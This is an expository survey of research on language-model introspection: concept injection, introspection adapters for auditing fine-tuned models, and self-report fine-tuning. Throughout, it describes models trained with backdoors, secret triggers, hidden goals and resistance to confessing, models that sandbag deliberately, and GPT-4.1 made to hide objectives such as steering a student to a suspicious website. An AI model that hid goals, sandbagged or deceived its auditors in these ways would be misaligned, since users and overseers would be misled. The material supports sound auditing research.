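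To test this, the researchers reset the strongest gates to their normal values during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also tested whether the model could name the injected concept when they began its answer for it with a claim to have detected one. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming seems to rely mostly on other parts of the model. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's results well.

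The process also involves more than a push towards "yes". For 23.3% of the pairs of easily detected concepts tested, the model detected an injection in both directions along the line between them. If a vector worked only by pointing towards "yes", its opposite should point towards "no". The model seems to have something like a general alarm for unusual activations. It is unclear whether the alarm represents the model's own processing or merely reacts to it, as in Singh and colleagues' example.

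A model's ability to detect injections depends on how developers train it to be an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, an openly documented model, false claims fell to almost zero after *preference training*, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, but not after training to imitate good answers.

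But assistant training may also teach models to deny what they detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also describe a result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who injected concepts into a Qwen model during an earlier part of the conversation. The model reported 0.3% of them at first, but 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works in such models. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal signal of a change.

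### Noise, dropout and the altered sentence

One objection to concept injection is that the vector may just be making the model talk about its concept. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this problem by using alterations with no meaning. They either added random noise to the activations or applied *dropout*, which sets a random share of them to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. They showed eight models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one sentence, and asked which one it was. All the models reached about 80% accuracy or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%.

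A model might pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check, the researchers asked easy questions about the sentences, such as which one was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would score 50%, but within a range of disturbance strengths the models scored above 95%. When the researchers showed the models a single undisturbed sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. When the sentence had been disturbed at the highest strengths in that range, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise.

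Without any examples, two Qwen models could tell to some extent whether the disturbance was noise or dropout. They did better as the disturbance grew stronger, but only when the answers used those words or synonyms such as "jitter" and "masking". This is hard to explain if the models detected only that something was wrong. The ability could also matter for reports of learning. Some developers use dropout only during training, so a model that recognised it could have a sign that it was in training, though many recent models train without dropout.

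These models may have succeeded because the task is easy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. They repeated this on copies of OLMo 3 32B saved at different stages of its original training.

| | Classifier | Model's own answer |
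|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | not given |
| After 8.4 billion words and word fragments | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would score 11.1%. The classifier beat this even when the network's weights were still random, so the network's basic design is enough to carry a trace of the injection forward. The model later learns to turn this trace into an answer. Rubin and colleagues therefore argue that a model could succeed at this task without being able to report anything else about its processing, such as the reasons for a decision. Their result also depended heavily on where the vector was injected. The finished model scored only 37.7% when the vector was in the seventh layer instead of the first.

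### A model that always answered "no change"

Ferrara found no ability to detect alterations in eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. In each main comparison, Ferrara altered one place in a model while it worked on a standard test question, then asked it whether its computation had changed. *Sham trials* used the same questions with no alteration. In the largest set, 11,216 pairs of altered and sham trials from two of the models, d′ was 0.004. The reports ranked an altered trial above a sham one 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

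Some models gave nearly the same answer every time. Among trials with usable answers, Mistral 7B reported a change on about 95% of altered trials and 90% of sham trials, while Qwen2.5 7B answered "no change" on all 94 altered trials and all 96 sham trials.

Qwen also stated its confidence in each answer, which averaged 0.620 on altered trials and 0.858 on sham trials. If someone picked one trial of each kind at random and guessed that the less confident answer came from the altered one, they would be right about 65% of the time. The model's confidence thus carried some information that its answers did not. But the alteration might have lowered its confidence in any answer, even to an unrelated question, so this is not yet evidence that it sensed a change. Qwen also showed the largest effect of the eight models, and Ferrara did not correct for having selected it.

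The information was available inside the models. A simple classifier using their activations distinguished altered from sham trials 95.8% of the time in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. In later layers, it made no errors on the 48 test trials.

Ferrara's results seem to conflict with those of Fornasiere and colleagues, who also tested an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, probably because the experiments differed. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer while the model read a sentence, told it to pay attention to how it processed that sentence, and compared the probabilities of two short answers. Ferrara altered a single layer and required a report in a fixed format, which Llama often failed to produce. A model can evidently detect some large disturbances when the question is easy to answer, but that doesn't reliably predict whether it would notice a smaller one during ordinary work.

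### Training models to detect alterations

If a model contains the signal but doesn't report it, training might teach it to. In *introspection fine-tuning*, Hahami and colleagues showed a model ten sentences, injected a vector into one, and trained the model to give that sentence's number. The table shows accuracy averaged over many layers and injection strengths. Guessing would score 10%.

| | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
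|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Trained on random noise | 14.9% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| Trained on concepts, always at the same layer | 28.2% | 22.0% | 22.7% |
| Trained on concepts, at varying layers | 60.6% | 34.7% | 28.3% |

The smallest model improved most, from chance level to 60.6%. The researchers suggest that training taught it a general way to read changes in its own activations. They support this with a task it had not practised, in which they injected a vector into two sentences and asked which injection was stronger. Average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%.

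Guessing on that task scores 50%, so the average gives little evidence of a new skill. The model may only have stopped favouring the weaker injection. The 52.2% came from a version that had also been trained to name the concept, and the version that scored 60.6% on the original task reached only 47.8% on this one. Accuracy did rise from 49.9% to 100% at one combination of layer and strengths. This is better evidence that the training carried over, although that combination was the best of many.

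The 1B model seems more likely to have gained a new detector than to have learned to use an existing ability to monitor itself. It showed almost no ability to detect alterations before training, and training on noise helped very little, although noise also disturbs the activations. Rubin and colleagues' results make this more plausible, because if a simple classifier can find the altered sentence, fine-tuning could build a similar classifier into the model. The same caution applies to a version of Qwen2.5 7B that Ferrara fine-tuned with an adapter. It correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, even though the alterations used random vectors that were not in its training. But Ferrara made the same kind of alteration at the same layer as in training, so the test does not show that the model would notice other kinds of alteration or alterations at other layers.

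Larger models may already have an ability that training can strengthen. Macar and colleagues trained only one vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. On 100 concepts left out of training, this raised detection by about 75 percentage points without any false claims. The added vector was the same whether or not there was an injection, so it could not detect one. It must have made the model's existing parts more sensitive, or the model more willing to report what they detected. The researchers favour this explanation, partly because detection still relied on mostly the same layers.

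Singh and colleagues suggest three tests that would give more convincing evidence of self-monitoring. The first is whether a model responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, the second is whether it can tell a real alteration from the sign that usually accompanies one, and the third is whether it uses the signal elsewhere, for instance by becoming more cautious about its answers. A fine-tuned model that gave the right sentence number but trusted its disturbed reasoning as much as before would fail the third test.

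## Training a model to describe what fine-tuning changed in it

*Tell Me About Yourself* found that a fine-tuned model can sometimes describe what it has learned without any help. Such reports are patchy, so researchers have tried to train models to produce them. This training requires many models, each paired with a correct description of what it learned. Ordinary fine-tuned models don't come with these descriptions, and it is very hard to work out what a difference between two models' weights does. It is much easier to choose a difference first and then train a model to have it.

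Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced *Diff Interpretation Tuning* in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made thousands of fine-tuned variants of one model, each with a change they had chosen, and trained a single adapter to work with all of them. With this adapter added, a variant answers questions about how it differs from the original model.

### One adapter for thousands of variants

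In the first test, researchers fine-tuned each variant from a copy of the original model to mention one topic, such as the American basketball league, the NBA, when a question began with a secret trigger, such as "Your SEP code is 432". Without the trigger, the variant was trained to answer like the original. GPT-4o mini wrote the training answers that mention the topic, in response to 270 questions on many subjects. When asked whether language models are smart, the NBA variant compares them to star basketball players if it sees the trigger and gives an ordinary answer if it does not.

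The researchers then froze the variants and trained the adapter A to minimise

L(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + A).

Here n is the number of variants, Mᵢ + A is a variant with the adapter added, qᵢ is a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct answer. The loss is the average surprisal of the correct answer. Suppose a variant's topic is Harry Potter. If the variant with the adapter gives "Harry" a probability of 0.5 and then "Potter" a probability of 0.9, the surprisal of that answer is 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 bits. Training adjusts only A to reduce the average.

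One adapter has to produce thousands of different answers, so the differences must come from the variants. The adapter might still learn to recognise each variant and memorise its answer, so the researchers trained it on 4,660 variants and tested it on 100 others with new topics. Another model rated each guess from 1 (little relation to the topic) to 5 (nearly identical). The table shows the averages for Qwen3 4B.

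| How the researchers looked for the topic | Score |
|---|---|
| Asked the variant what topic it was trained on | 1.21 |
| Asked 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess | 1.38 |
| Asked about the topic, with the trigger | 3.28 |
| Asked 20 ordinary questions, with the trigger, and had another model guess | 4.73 |
| Asked about the topic, with the adapter and no trigger | 4.76 |

The adapter did as well as an investigator who already knew the trigger, and 87 of its 100 answers got the top mark. The method needs many training variants, though each costs less than two cents of computing. The score rose from 3.24 with 72 variants to 4.73 with 1,165.

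A second test used new knowledge instead of a habit. The researchers trained each variant on 100 news stories that expanded one headline, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, but never stated it. When asked for the headline, the variants scored 4.22 with the adapter and 1.00 without it, across 100 held-out variants. The knowledge was easier to extract without the adapter than one would think from the 1.00. When the researchers asked a variant to write a short news story and had another model summarise it, they scored 3.65.

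### Where the method stopped working

An adapter trained on one kind of change was almost useless on the other. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news variants, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic variants, about the same as some variants scored with no adapter. Neither adapter had given the model a general ability to describe what it had learned. Goel and colleagues blame the poor transfer on the small and uniform training data.

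The researchers also trained an adapter on the topic variants to report the three digits of the trigger. It got 0 of 100 right in each of the five models they tested, no better than guessing. They speculate that a trigger may be harder to report than a habit for the same reason that a password is hard to recover from a program that only checks it. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so may take a very long search. Similarly, a variant may only need to start acting like a fan to report its topic, but to report its trigger it would have to work out which input passes its own check. Whatever the reason, the result limits what people can learn from the reports, since "I talk about basketball" is an incomplete description of a model that does so only after a code.

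Every variant in these tests had learned something, and every question was written on that assumption, so "nothing" was never the correct answer during training. This became a serious problem when researchers applied the method more widely.

### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger models and a much more varied set of behaviours. They built 682 model variants of eight kinds, and most experiments used variants of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

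| Kind of behaviour | Variants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden abilities | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Harmful behaviour among distractions | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless quirks |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
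| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

They tried to remove clues that would let a model repeat a description it had read. For example, they rewrote answers that stated the rule of thumb behind a choice.

The first stage of training uses the same loss as Diff Interpretation Tuning. The second is meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers held back a tenth of the behaviours, had the adapter describe the variants with those behaviours many times, and had another model score each description from 1 to 10 against the truth. They then used *direct preference optimisation*, which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The better description had to score at least 7, and at least 2 points more than the other. Other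 pairs matched the correct description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Adapters that went through this stage gave correct reports more often.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The models were also trained not to confess. An automated investigator questions each model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. With an introspection adapter, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internals. This scoring rule is reasonable for an auditor who can check every lead, but nine wrong guesses carry no penalty, so the success rate doesn't show how often the adapter is wrong.

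In a harder case, an earlier team had taught a model 52 behaviours that all served one purpose, getting high marks from the system that scored its answers. The model reported 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never mentioned their purpose.

Larger models gave better reports. On held-out variants of Qwen3, the share of responses that correctly described the behaviour rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. More varied training data also helped. Increasing the kinds of behaviour in the training set from one to seven raised the share of correct reports on held-out variants from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, whose behaviours are less like the training set, the share rose only from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

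All these percentages measure correct reports among models that have something to report. Shenoy and colleagues point out in their online summary that such a rate covers only true positives. As with model A in the opening example, a high rate does not make a "yes" reliable, because it leaves out false positives.

### Reports of behaviours the model does not have

When Shenoy and colleagues added the adapter to models that lacked the behaviours in its training set, the models tended to report those behaviours anyway. The problem was worst in the unmodified Llama, where many reports described habits from that training set. These were false reports of learning, because nobody had taught the model those habits.

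This failure matters more than the success on AuditBench, because a developer who audits a model does not know whether it has learned anything bad, and most fine-tuned models have probably not learned to play down fire risks. Martha's detector fired without identifying the new fact, whereas an introspection adapter describes a change even when none has occurred.

The training encourages the model to report a learned behaviour even when it has none. As in Goel and colleagues' tests, each variant came with a behaviour to describe. The second stage does not correct this. Under its instructions, the scoring model gives a bland statement such as "I try to be helpful and accurate" 3 points out of 10. Such an answer can lose a comparison but never win one, even though a model with nothing unusual to report should say something close to it. This resembles the rule that gives a learner one point for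 every claim to have learned something.

The training labels were also sometimes wrong. Some variants, especially those with rare quirks, never showed the labelled behaviour when the researchers tested them. The researchers kept these variants in the training set, so the adapter was trained to report behaviours that the models apparently lacked. Leaving them out made little difference to the rate of correct reports, but that rate does not measure false reports.

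The adapter's answers also depend on which behaviours were common in its own training, not just on what the model has learned. When the researchers included the harmless roles in the adapter's training, the average share of correct reports on the AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the adapter had become less likely to report anything harmful.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Taras Kutsyk and Bartosz Zieliński found the same weakness in an outside test of a released introspection adapter, which they applied to eight versions of Qwen3 14B. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five responses named the right behaviour. Every question was a hit for a model that slips French phrases into English answers, but none was for a model that switches to French altogether,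 where at least 99% of the responses confidently described some other behaviour. Across all eight models, 59% of responses described a behaviour the model did not have. One of the eight had been trained only on ordinary answers written by people, and the wrong reports about it were mostly invented quirks.

The hit rate depended as much on how a model learned a behaviour as on which behaviour it learned. When Kutsyk and Zieliński taught a model the French-phrases habit with a different adapter configuration, the rate fell from 100% to 10%. Correct reports often also contained a false detail, such as a claim that the model switches to French when the user greets it in Spanish.

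They also built an alternative that trains a separate reporting adapter for each model under audit. It compares the model's activations on its own fine-tuning data with its activations on ordinary prompts, then trains the adapter to keep the difference active while the model describes itself. The method had some success on all eight models and cut the share of invented behaviours to 29%, though that is still a lot of false leads. It also needs the fine-tuning data, which an auditor may not have.

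Part of the trouble may be memorisation. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an introspection adapter had nearly memorised its 520 training models after about 300 steps, and that further training made it slightly worse on AuditBench. Their remedy is to blend pairs of training models,

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two variants and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The blend usually has some of both behaviours, so the correct answer is a description that combines them. This gives the adapter a large supply of new models at no extra cost. Correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. In the hardest group, which combined planted documents with the strongest training against confessing, the gain was only 0.36 points. Blending cannot create a behaviour that neither parent has, and it cannot create a model with nothing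 to report either.

A more direct fix would be to add unchanged models, and models fine-tuned on ordinary data, to the adapter's training set, with "I find nothing unusual" as the correct answer. A side experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that adapters can learn to answer no. They added questions such as "Do you have this behaviour?", followed by a description, and the adapter learned to answer them with over 90% accuracy. An auditor could use these questions to check an open-ended report. But every model in the adapter's training set had some trained-in behaviour, so this result is weak evidence about models that have none.

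### What one report is worth

In an earlier exercise, one team trained models to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly at something they can do well. Another team tried ten ways of detecting this, and none worked reliably. Shenoy and colleagues added their adapter to two of the sandbagging models, which came from the UK AI Security Institute, and 33.0% of the responses claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance. The figure was 15.8% for AuditBench models, which have other bad behaviours but do not sandbag.

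Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides abilities, and one response claims that it does. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be hiding abilities, and 33 of those would give this response. The other 900 would not be, but 142 of them would give it too. Only 33 of the 175 models that make the claim are hiding anything, so the auditor's suspicion should rise from 10% to about 19%. The same calculation in odds is

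(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.330 / 0.158) = 0.23,

or about 1 to 4. The two rates give a d′ of about 0.56, compared with 1.90 for model B in the opening example.

Asking again adds limited evidence because the responses all come from the same model and adapter. If something about a harmless model triggers the claim once, it will probably do so again. Five such claims in a row would raise the suspicion from 10% to about 82% if the responses were independent, but the increase should be smaller when they come from one model. A better method is to collect many responses and compare how often the claim appears with how often it appears for a wide range of models known to be harmless.

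Shenoy and colleagues list reasons why even the factor of two may be too generous. The two sandbagging models may resemble the sandbagging variants in the training set in some other way, such as answer style. The comparison group was small and included no harmless fine-tuned versions of Llama 70B, because the researchers had none. The details of the reports were also wrong. A typical one described a model that answers questions about current events incorrectly unless given a password, which copies the form of the training examples and does not match what the two models do. The adapter seems to have detected something, but its description came largely from its own training.

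A report that doubles an auditor's suspicion is still useful if the auditor has time to investigate, particularly where ten other methods failed. But it is a poor basis for telling a customer what a model has learned. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* warns that methods for strengthening introspection could make reports more convincing without making them more faithful. It recommends checking how often a model agrees with unusual false claims, and treating the model's reports as one signal among several.

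### Drawing out knowledge or reading it from outside

Researchers disagree about what these adapters do. A fine-tuned model may already have information about its new behaviour in a form it could put into words, so the adapter only needs to get the model to state it. Or the adapter may have learned to interpret changes in weights, as an external tool would, even though it is inside the model.

Shenoy and colleagues favour the first account. Their best evidence comes from replacing the adapter for Qwen3 14B with a single vector added to the activations at one layer. The same vector was used for every variant, and it made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent. A fixed vector holds no information about which behaviour a particular variant has learned, so that information must have come from the variant. The result is also consistent with Macar and colleagues' work on a trained vector for Gemma,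 which *Leveraging Introspection for Alignment* discusses alongside introspection adapters. The absolute effect was probably modest, because Qwen3 models seldom reported their behaviour without help. A rank-1 adapter at one layer did much better, reaching 68.9% of the full adapter's performance.

The researchers also examined the activations of a variant that adds a safety warning to every sentence. They used the *logit lens*, which converts activations from partway through a model into the words the model would produce if processing stopped there. When they asked the variant about itself without an adapter, words related to the warnings appeared in the middle layers and faded before the end. With a small adapter, those words lasted to the final layer, and the variant described this behavior.

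But the words might be there because the variant was about to add a warning, as it does to every answer. The adapter could then produce a correct report by setting off that habit and turning it into a sentence that begins with "I". Goel and colleagues use much the same idea to explain the missing triggers. As with the steering vector for risk, such a report would depend on what the model had learned, but the model would not have examined itself.

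Some evidence shows that reports can depend on the learning and not only on the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved a model at five points while it was learning to switch to French, and trained one of their reporting adapters for each. The data were the same every time. The hit rate was at most 8% before the model had properly learned the behaviour and over 50% afterwards. Guo, Ruis and colleagues likewise report in *Introspective Coupling* that trained explanations can match a model's current behaviour better than the behaviour they were trained on.

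The second account comes from the way Goel and colleagues derived their method. They started by looking for an interpreter, a model that takes a change in weights as its input and describes it. They chose the original model M with an adapter A, and the simplest way to give it the change δ was to add δ to its weights. Since the order of addition makes no difference,

(M + A) + δ = (M + δ) + A.

The left side is an interpreter that receives a change to describe, and the right side is a fine-tuned model that receives the ability to describe itself. Both have exactly the same weights, so nothing about the finished system can show which description is right. Experiments can test how much A contributes and how much M + δ could already do without it.

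Several of the failures suggest that the adapter, A, does much of the interpreting itself. If A only let the model report knowledge it already had, training A on topics should have made it somewhat useful for news. The configuration of the adapter that taught the model a habit should also matter less. An adapter that had learned to interpret one type of input would be expected to fail in these ways when given another.

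Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested adapters on changes that nobody had planted. They downloaded 213 versions of two models that members of the public had fine-tuned for many purposes, and measured whether each version had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to make the models report the change. They also trained a probe on the fine-tuned models' activations, and a new type of adapter that receives the contributions of the original weights and of the fine-tuning separately. The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" for models and types of harm left out of training.

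| | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

On this measure, the standard adapter did no better than repeating one answer. Both the adapter and the probe did better on new models when the types of harm were familiar. For new types of harm in familiar models, the probe did better than the standard adapter on average. A change that a probe can find is present in the activations, which fits the first account, but finding it doesn't require self-knowledge. Unlike the probe, the adapters can also describe the change in ordinary language, and both types of adapter wrote much better descriptions than the fine-tuned models did without one.

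Yoshida and colleagues then paired models that had become safer with models that had become riskier, gave both the opening "I became slightly", and copied activations from one to the other. Copying the outputs of the original weights in late layers had the largest effect on whether the next word was "safer" or "riskier", and copying the outputs of the adapter's added weights had much less. The original weights may therefore form the judgment themselves, or they may only transmit a judgment that the adapter helped to form, since the late layers receive activations that the adapter has already altered in earlier layers.

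The improvement with size is also ambiguous. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) points out that when a model interprets itself, a larger model is also a larger interpreter. Qwen3 14B may give better reports because it knows more about what it has learned, or because it is better at reading weight changes of any kind.

A fairer test would compare the model's self-reports with an outsider's reports, as Binder and colleagues did. The outsider could use LoRAcles, a method from Boëlle and colleagues that breaks weight changes into simpler components and feeds them to a language model trained to describe them. If an outside model of equal ability, trained on the same variants, described new variants just as well, the changed model would have no advantage in reporting its own changes. Researchers could also use the method from *Identifying Introspection From the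 Inside* to check whether a behaviour and the report of it depend on the same parts of the fine-tuned model.

Shenoy and colleagues describe the result in two ways. In the abstract of their conference version, they claim "faithful introspection", even in the original model. In the full paper, they do not claim introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense, and they acknowledge that many of the original model's reports are inventions. The evidence for the stronger claim comes from two AuditBench models that they used as starting points in place of the ordinary Llama. Each already had a hidden behaviour that the adapter never learned to report, and each described it in only 8% to 10% of responses, compared with none before. The effect is real, and it is surprising because the behaviour was present throughout the adapter's training and could have passed for normal.

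On either account, the reports come from a copy of the model, to which an auditor adds the adapter only for questioning. Users talk to the version without the adapter, which described its trained behaviour less than 10% of the time in the Qwen3 tests.

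## Training reports to stay true as the model changes

An introspection adapter describes a finished model, but developers often train their models further. A model that has learned to describe itself may then give outdated descriptions. For example, it might correctly report that it gives in when users object, later learn to stop giving in, and still make the same report. Training a model to describe itself can also cause this problem, because the training may change the behaviour it describes.

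Guo and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations keep up with changes in its behaviour. They trained models on explanations of an earlier version's behaviour, let the models' behaviour change, and checked whether the models' explanations fitted the earlier version or the current one better. They call it *introspective coupling* when the explanations fit the current version better.

### Explaining the effect of a hint

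The explanations in these experiments are *counterfactual*, meaning they state what the model would do if part of its input were missing. In the main task, the model sees a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A". Suppose it answers A with the hint and B without it. The correct explanation is that its answer would change to B without the hint. Researchers can check this by removing the hint and asking again. If the model later learns to ignore hints and answers B either way, the correct explanation is that its answer would stay the same.

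Two other tasks used the same format. In one, the question was whether the model's verdict on a person in a Reddit story depended on the instruction before the story. In the other, the question was whether the model's refusal of a request depended on the user's stated role, such as a sex-education teacher.

The researchers started from an original model M₀, usually Qwen3 8B, and trained it to minimise

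L(M) = average of [−log p_M(e | q)] + λ × average of [KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))].

The first term is the surprisal of e, the correct explanation of the original model's behaviour, given q, the question about that behaviour. The second term penalises the current model for drifting from the original model's answers y to ordinary inputs x. It measures the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure as Bayesian surprise. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and was usually 1.

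The penalty reduced the drift, but the trained model still behaved differently from the original on some questions. None of the explanations it was trained on were based on this new behaviour. Where the correct explanations for the two versions disagreed, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better. With the penalty, the explanations of four other models, the largest with 32 billion weights, also matched their current behaviour better on the hint task.

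The new behaviour might simply have been easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first model's new behaviour and on correct explanations of it. The copy explained the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the first model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. The work on introspection adapters lacks this kind of comparison with an outsider. The gap is good evidence of an advantage in explaining oneself, although the outsider was only as capable as the model it explained, and Binder and colleagues' definition requires a more capable one.

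### How accurate the training explanations must be

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling requires the training explanations to stay mostly true of the model as it changes. Late in training, the model's behaviour matched the original model's about 86% of the time with the penalty and about 54% without it.

To test this directly, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share was true of the current model and the rest were wrong. When at least 70% were true, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than they fitted the original model's. At 60% or below, they fitted neither well. In all these runs, the model's behaviour matched the original's only about half the time, so similarity to the original cannot explain the difference.

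The 70% threshold comes from one model on one task. The researchers also raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to five times its usual value because wrong explanations did little damage at the usual rate. Another experiment is hard to reconcile with a general threshold. The researchers replaced all of Qwen's training explanations with explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, which agree with Qwen's only 53% of the time. Qwen still explained its own current behaviour better than Llama's, though its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Random errors may do more harm than a consistent description of a different model.

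The results for different learning rates contradict the researchers' account more directly. At higher rates, the model drifted further from the original, so the fixed explanations described it less well. By their account, this should have weakened coupling, but the advantage for current behaviour grew, although the explanations became less accurate overall. At the lowest rate, there was no advantage. The size of the change to the weights seems to matter too. When the researchers trained adapters instead of the whole model, coupling appeared only at rank 96 and above, although behaviour also drifted at lower ranks. Guo and colleagues treat these results as an open problem and suspect that several factors interact.

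### Copying activations between questions

A model's explanations might follow its behaviour because both rely on the same internal computation. To test this, the researchers used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint, where the hint changed the model's answer to one question but not the other. They copied the activations for one word at one layer from the first question to the second and measured how far the answer moved. They repeated this with the prompts that ask for an explanation, which contain the same questions.

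The size of each effect was

(ℓ_patched − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_target),

where ℓ is the model's score for a particular output before it turns scores into probabilities. If the score is 1 for the target question, 5 for the source question and 3 after copying, the effect is 0.5.

Copying tended to change the explanation in the same places where it changed the answer. The correlation was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the one trained without it, and about 0.20 in the original model. The prompts shared the same text in all three models, so shared text alone does not explain the 0.89 correlation.

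The match was much less complete for the answer the model would give without the hint. Copying in one direction changed this answer and the explanation together, but copying in the other direction did not, and the researchers cannot explain why. Like the shared parts in Atkinson and colleagues' models, such a match does not prove that the model inspects itself.

### Further training that changes the behaviour

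Most of the drift in these experiments was a side effect of the explanation training, but Guo and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour on purpose. Alongside the usual explanation training, they taught it the answers to invented science questions, such as which label belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", without giving it any explanations for these questions.

The model was then 90.5% accurate at explaining how hints affected its answers to those questions, and 79.8% accurate on new invented questions. It had to state the arbitrary answer it would give without the hint, which it could not work out from general knowledge. A model not trained on the invented questions could explain this model's answers only at chance level.

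The researchers then mixed in more ordinary training data, including real conversations with chatbots, unusually warm replies that make models more flattering, and blunt refusals. In all four combinations they tried, the models' behaviour changed, and their explanations matched the new behaviour better than the old.

Developers could use this to notice unintended effects of training without writing new explanations each time. But in every case the explanation training ran at the same time as the other training, so the experiments do not show that explanations would stay accurate if the model kept changing after the explanation training ended. To get a report of learning, a developer has to compare answers from two dates, as with Vaugrante and colleagues' self-ratings. The model also answers only one kind of question, about a part of the input that researchers chose in advance. If that part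 almost never affects the model's behaviour, the training teaches the model only to repeat "would not change".

### Learning to admit factual mistakes

The models in these experiments had no reason to hide how they behaved. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, studied models instructed to lie. Their method, *self-report fine-tuning*, uses 385 school-level questions, each in two versions. In one version, the assistant answers correctly and, when the user asks whether the answer was true, says yes. In the other, it answers falsely and admits this when asked. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the admissions, deliberately teaching it to make mistakes as well as admit them. On new questions, it gave false answers 39% of the time and correctly reported whether its answer was true 96% of the time.

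The researchers then gave the model tasks with a hidden objective. In one, it tutors a student while steering them to a suspicious website. In another, it books travel and secretly favours American Airlines despite higher fares. They instructed the model to keep the objective secret. Afterwards, they asked it to choose between statements such as "I have hidden goals beyond helping the user" and its opposite.

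They scored the answers with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of admissions that are true and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. The original model scored 0 and the fine-tuned one 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. The fine-tuned model usually held up when the researchers also gave it a harmless cover story to tell, but in a task where it had to obtain the user's email address, the share of details fell from 55% to 7%.

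Some answers copied the training too closely. Asked whether its objective had other details, the model sometimes replied, "Yes, my last reply was accurate."

Training the model only to admit false answers already in the conversation removed most of the benefit. GPT-4.1 admitted such answers almost perfectly without training. Training it to give false answers without any admissions cut its accuracy in judging its own answers to 72%. Admission training therefore seems to help mainly where the model would otherwise misreport.

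In another experiment, Li and colleagues separated honesty from accuracy by using very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to call those answers false, which was correct, mostly removed the effect on hidden objectives. Training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, restored much of the effect. Rewarding a model for admitting errors it does not know about may therefore not teach it honesty.

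The fine-tuned model may also have revealed the secret because it had become worse at following developer instructions that conflicted with a user's request. The order to keep the secret was a developer instruction. In a separate test of such conflicts, the model's compliance with the developer fell from 72% to 61%. The researchers think this contributed to the admissions but is unlikely to explain them all.

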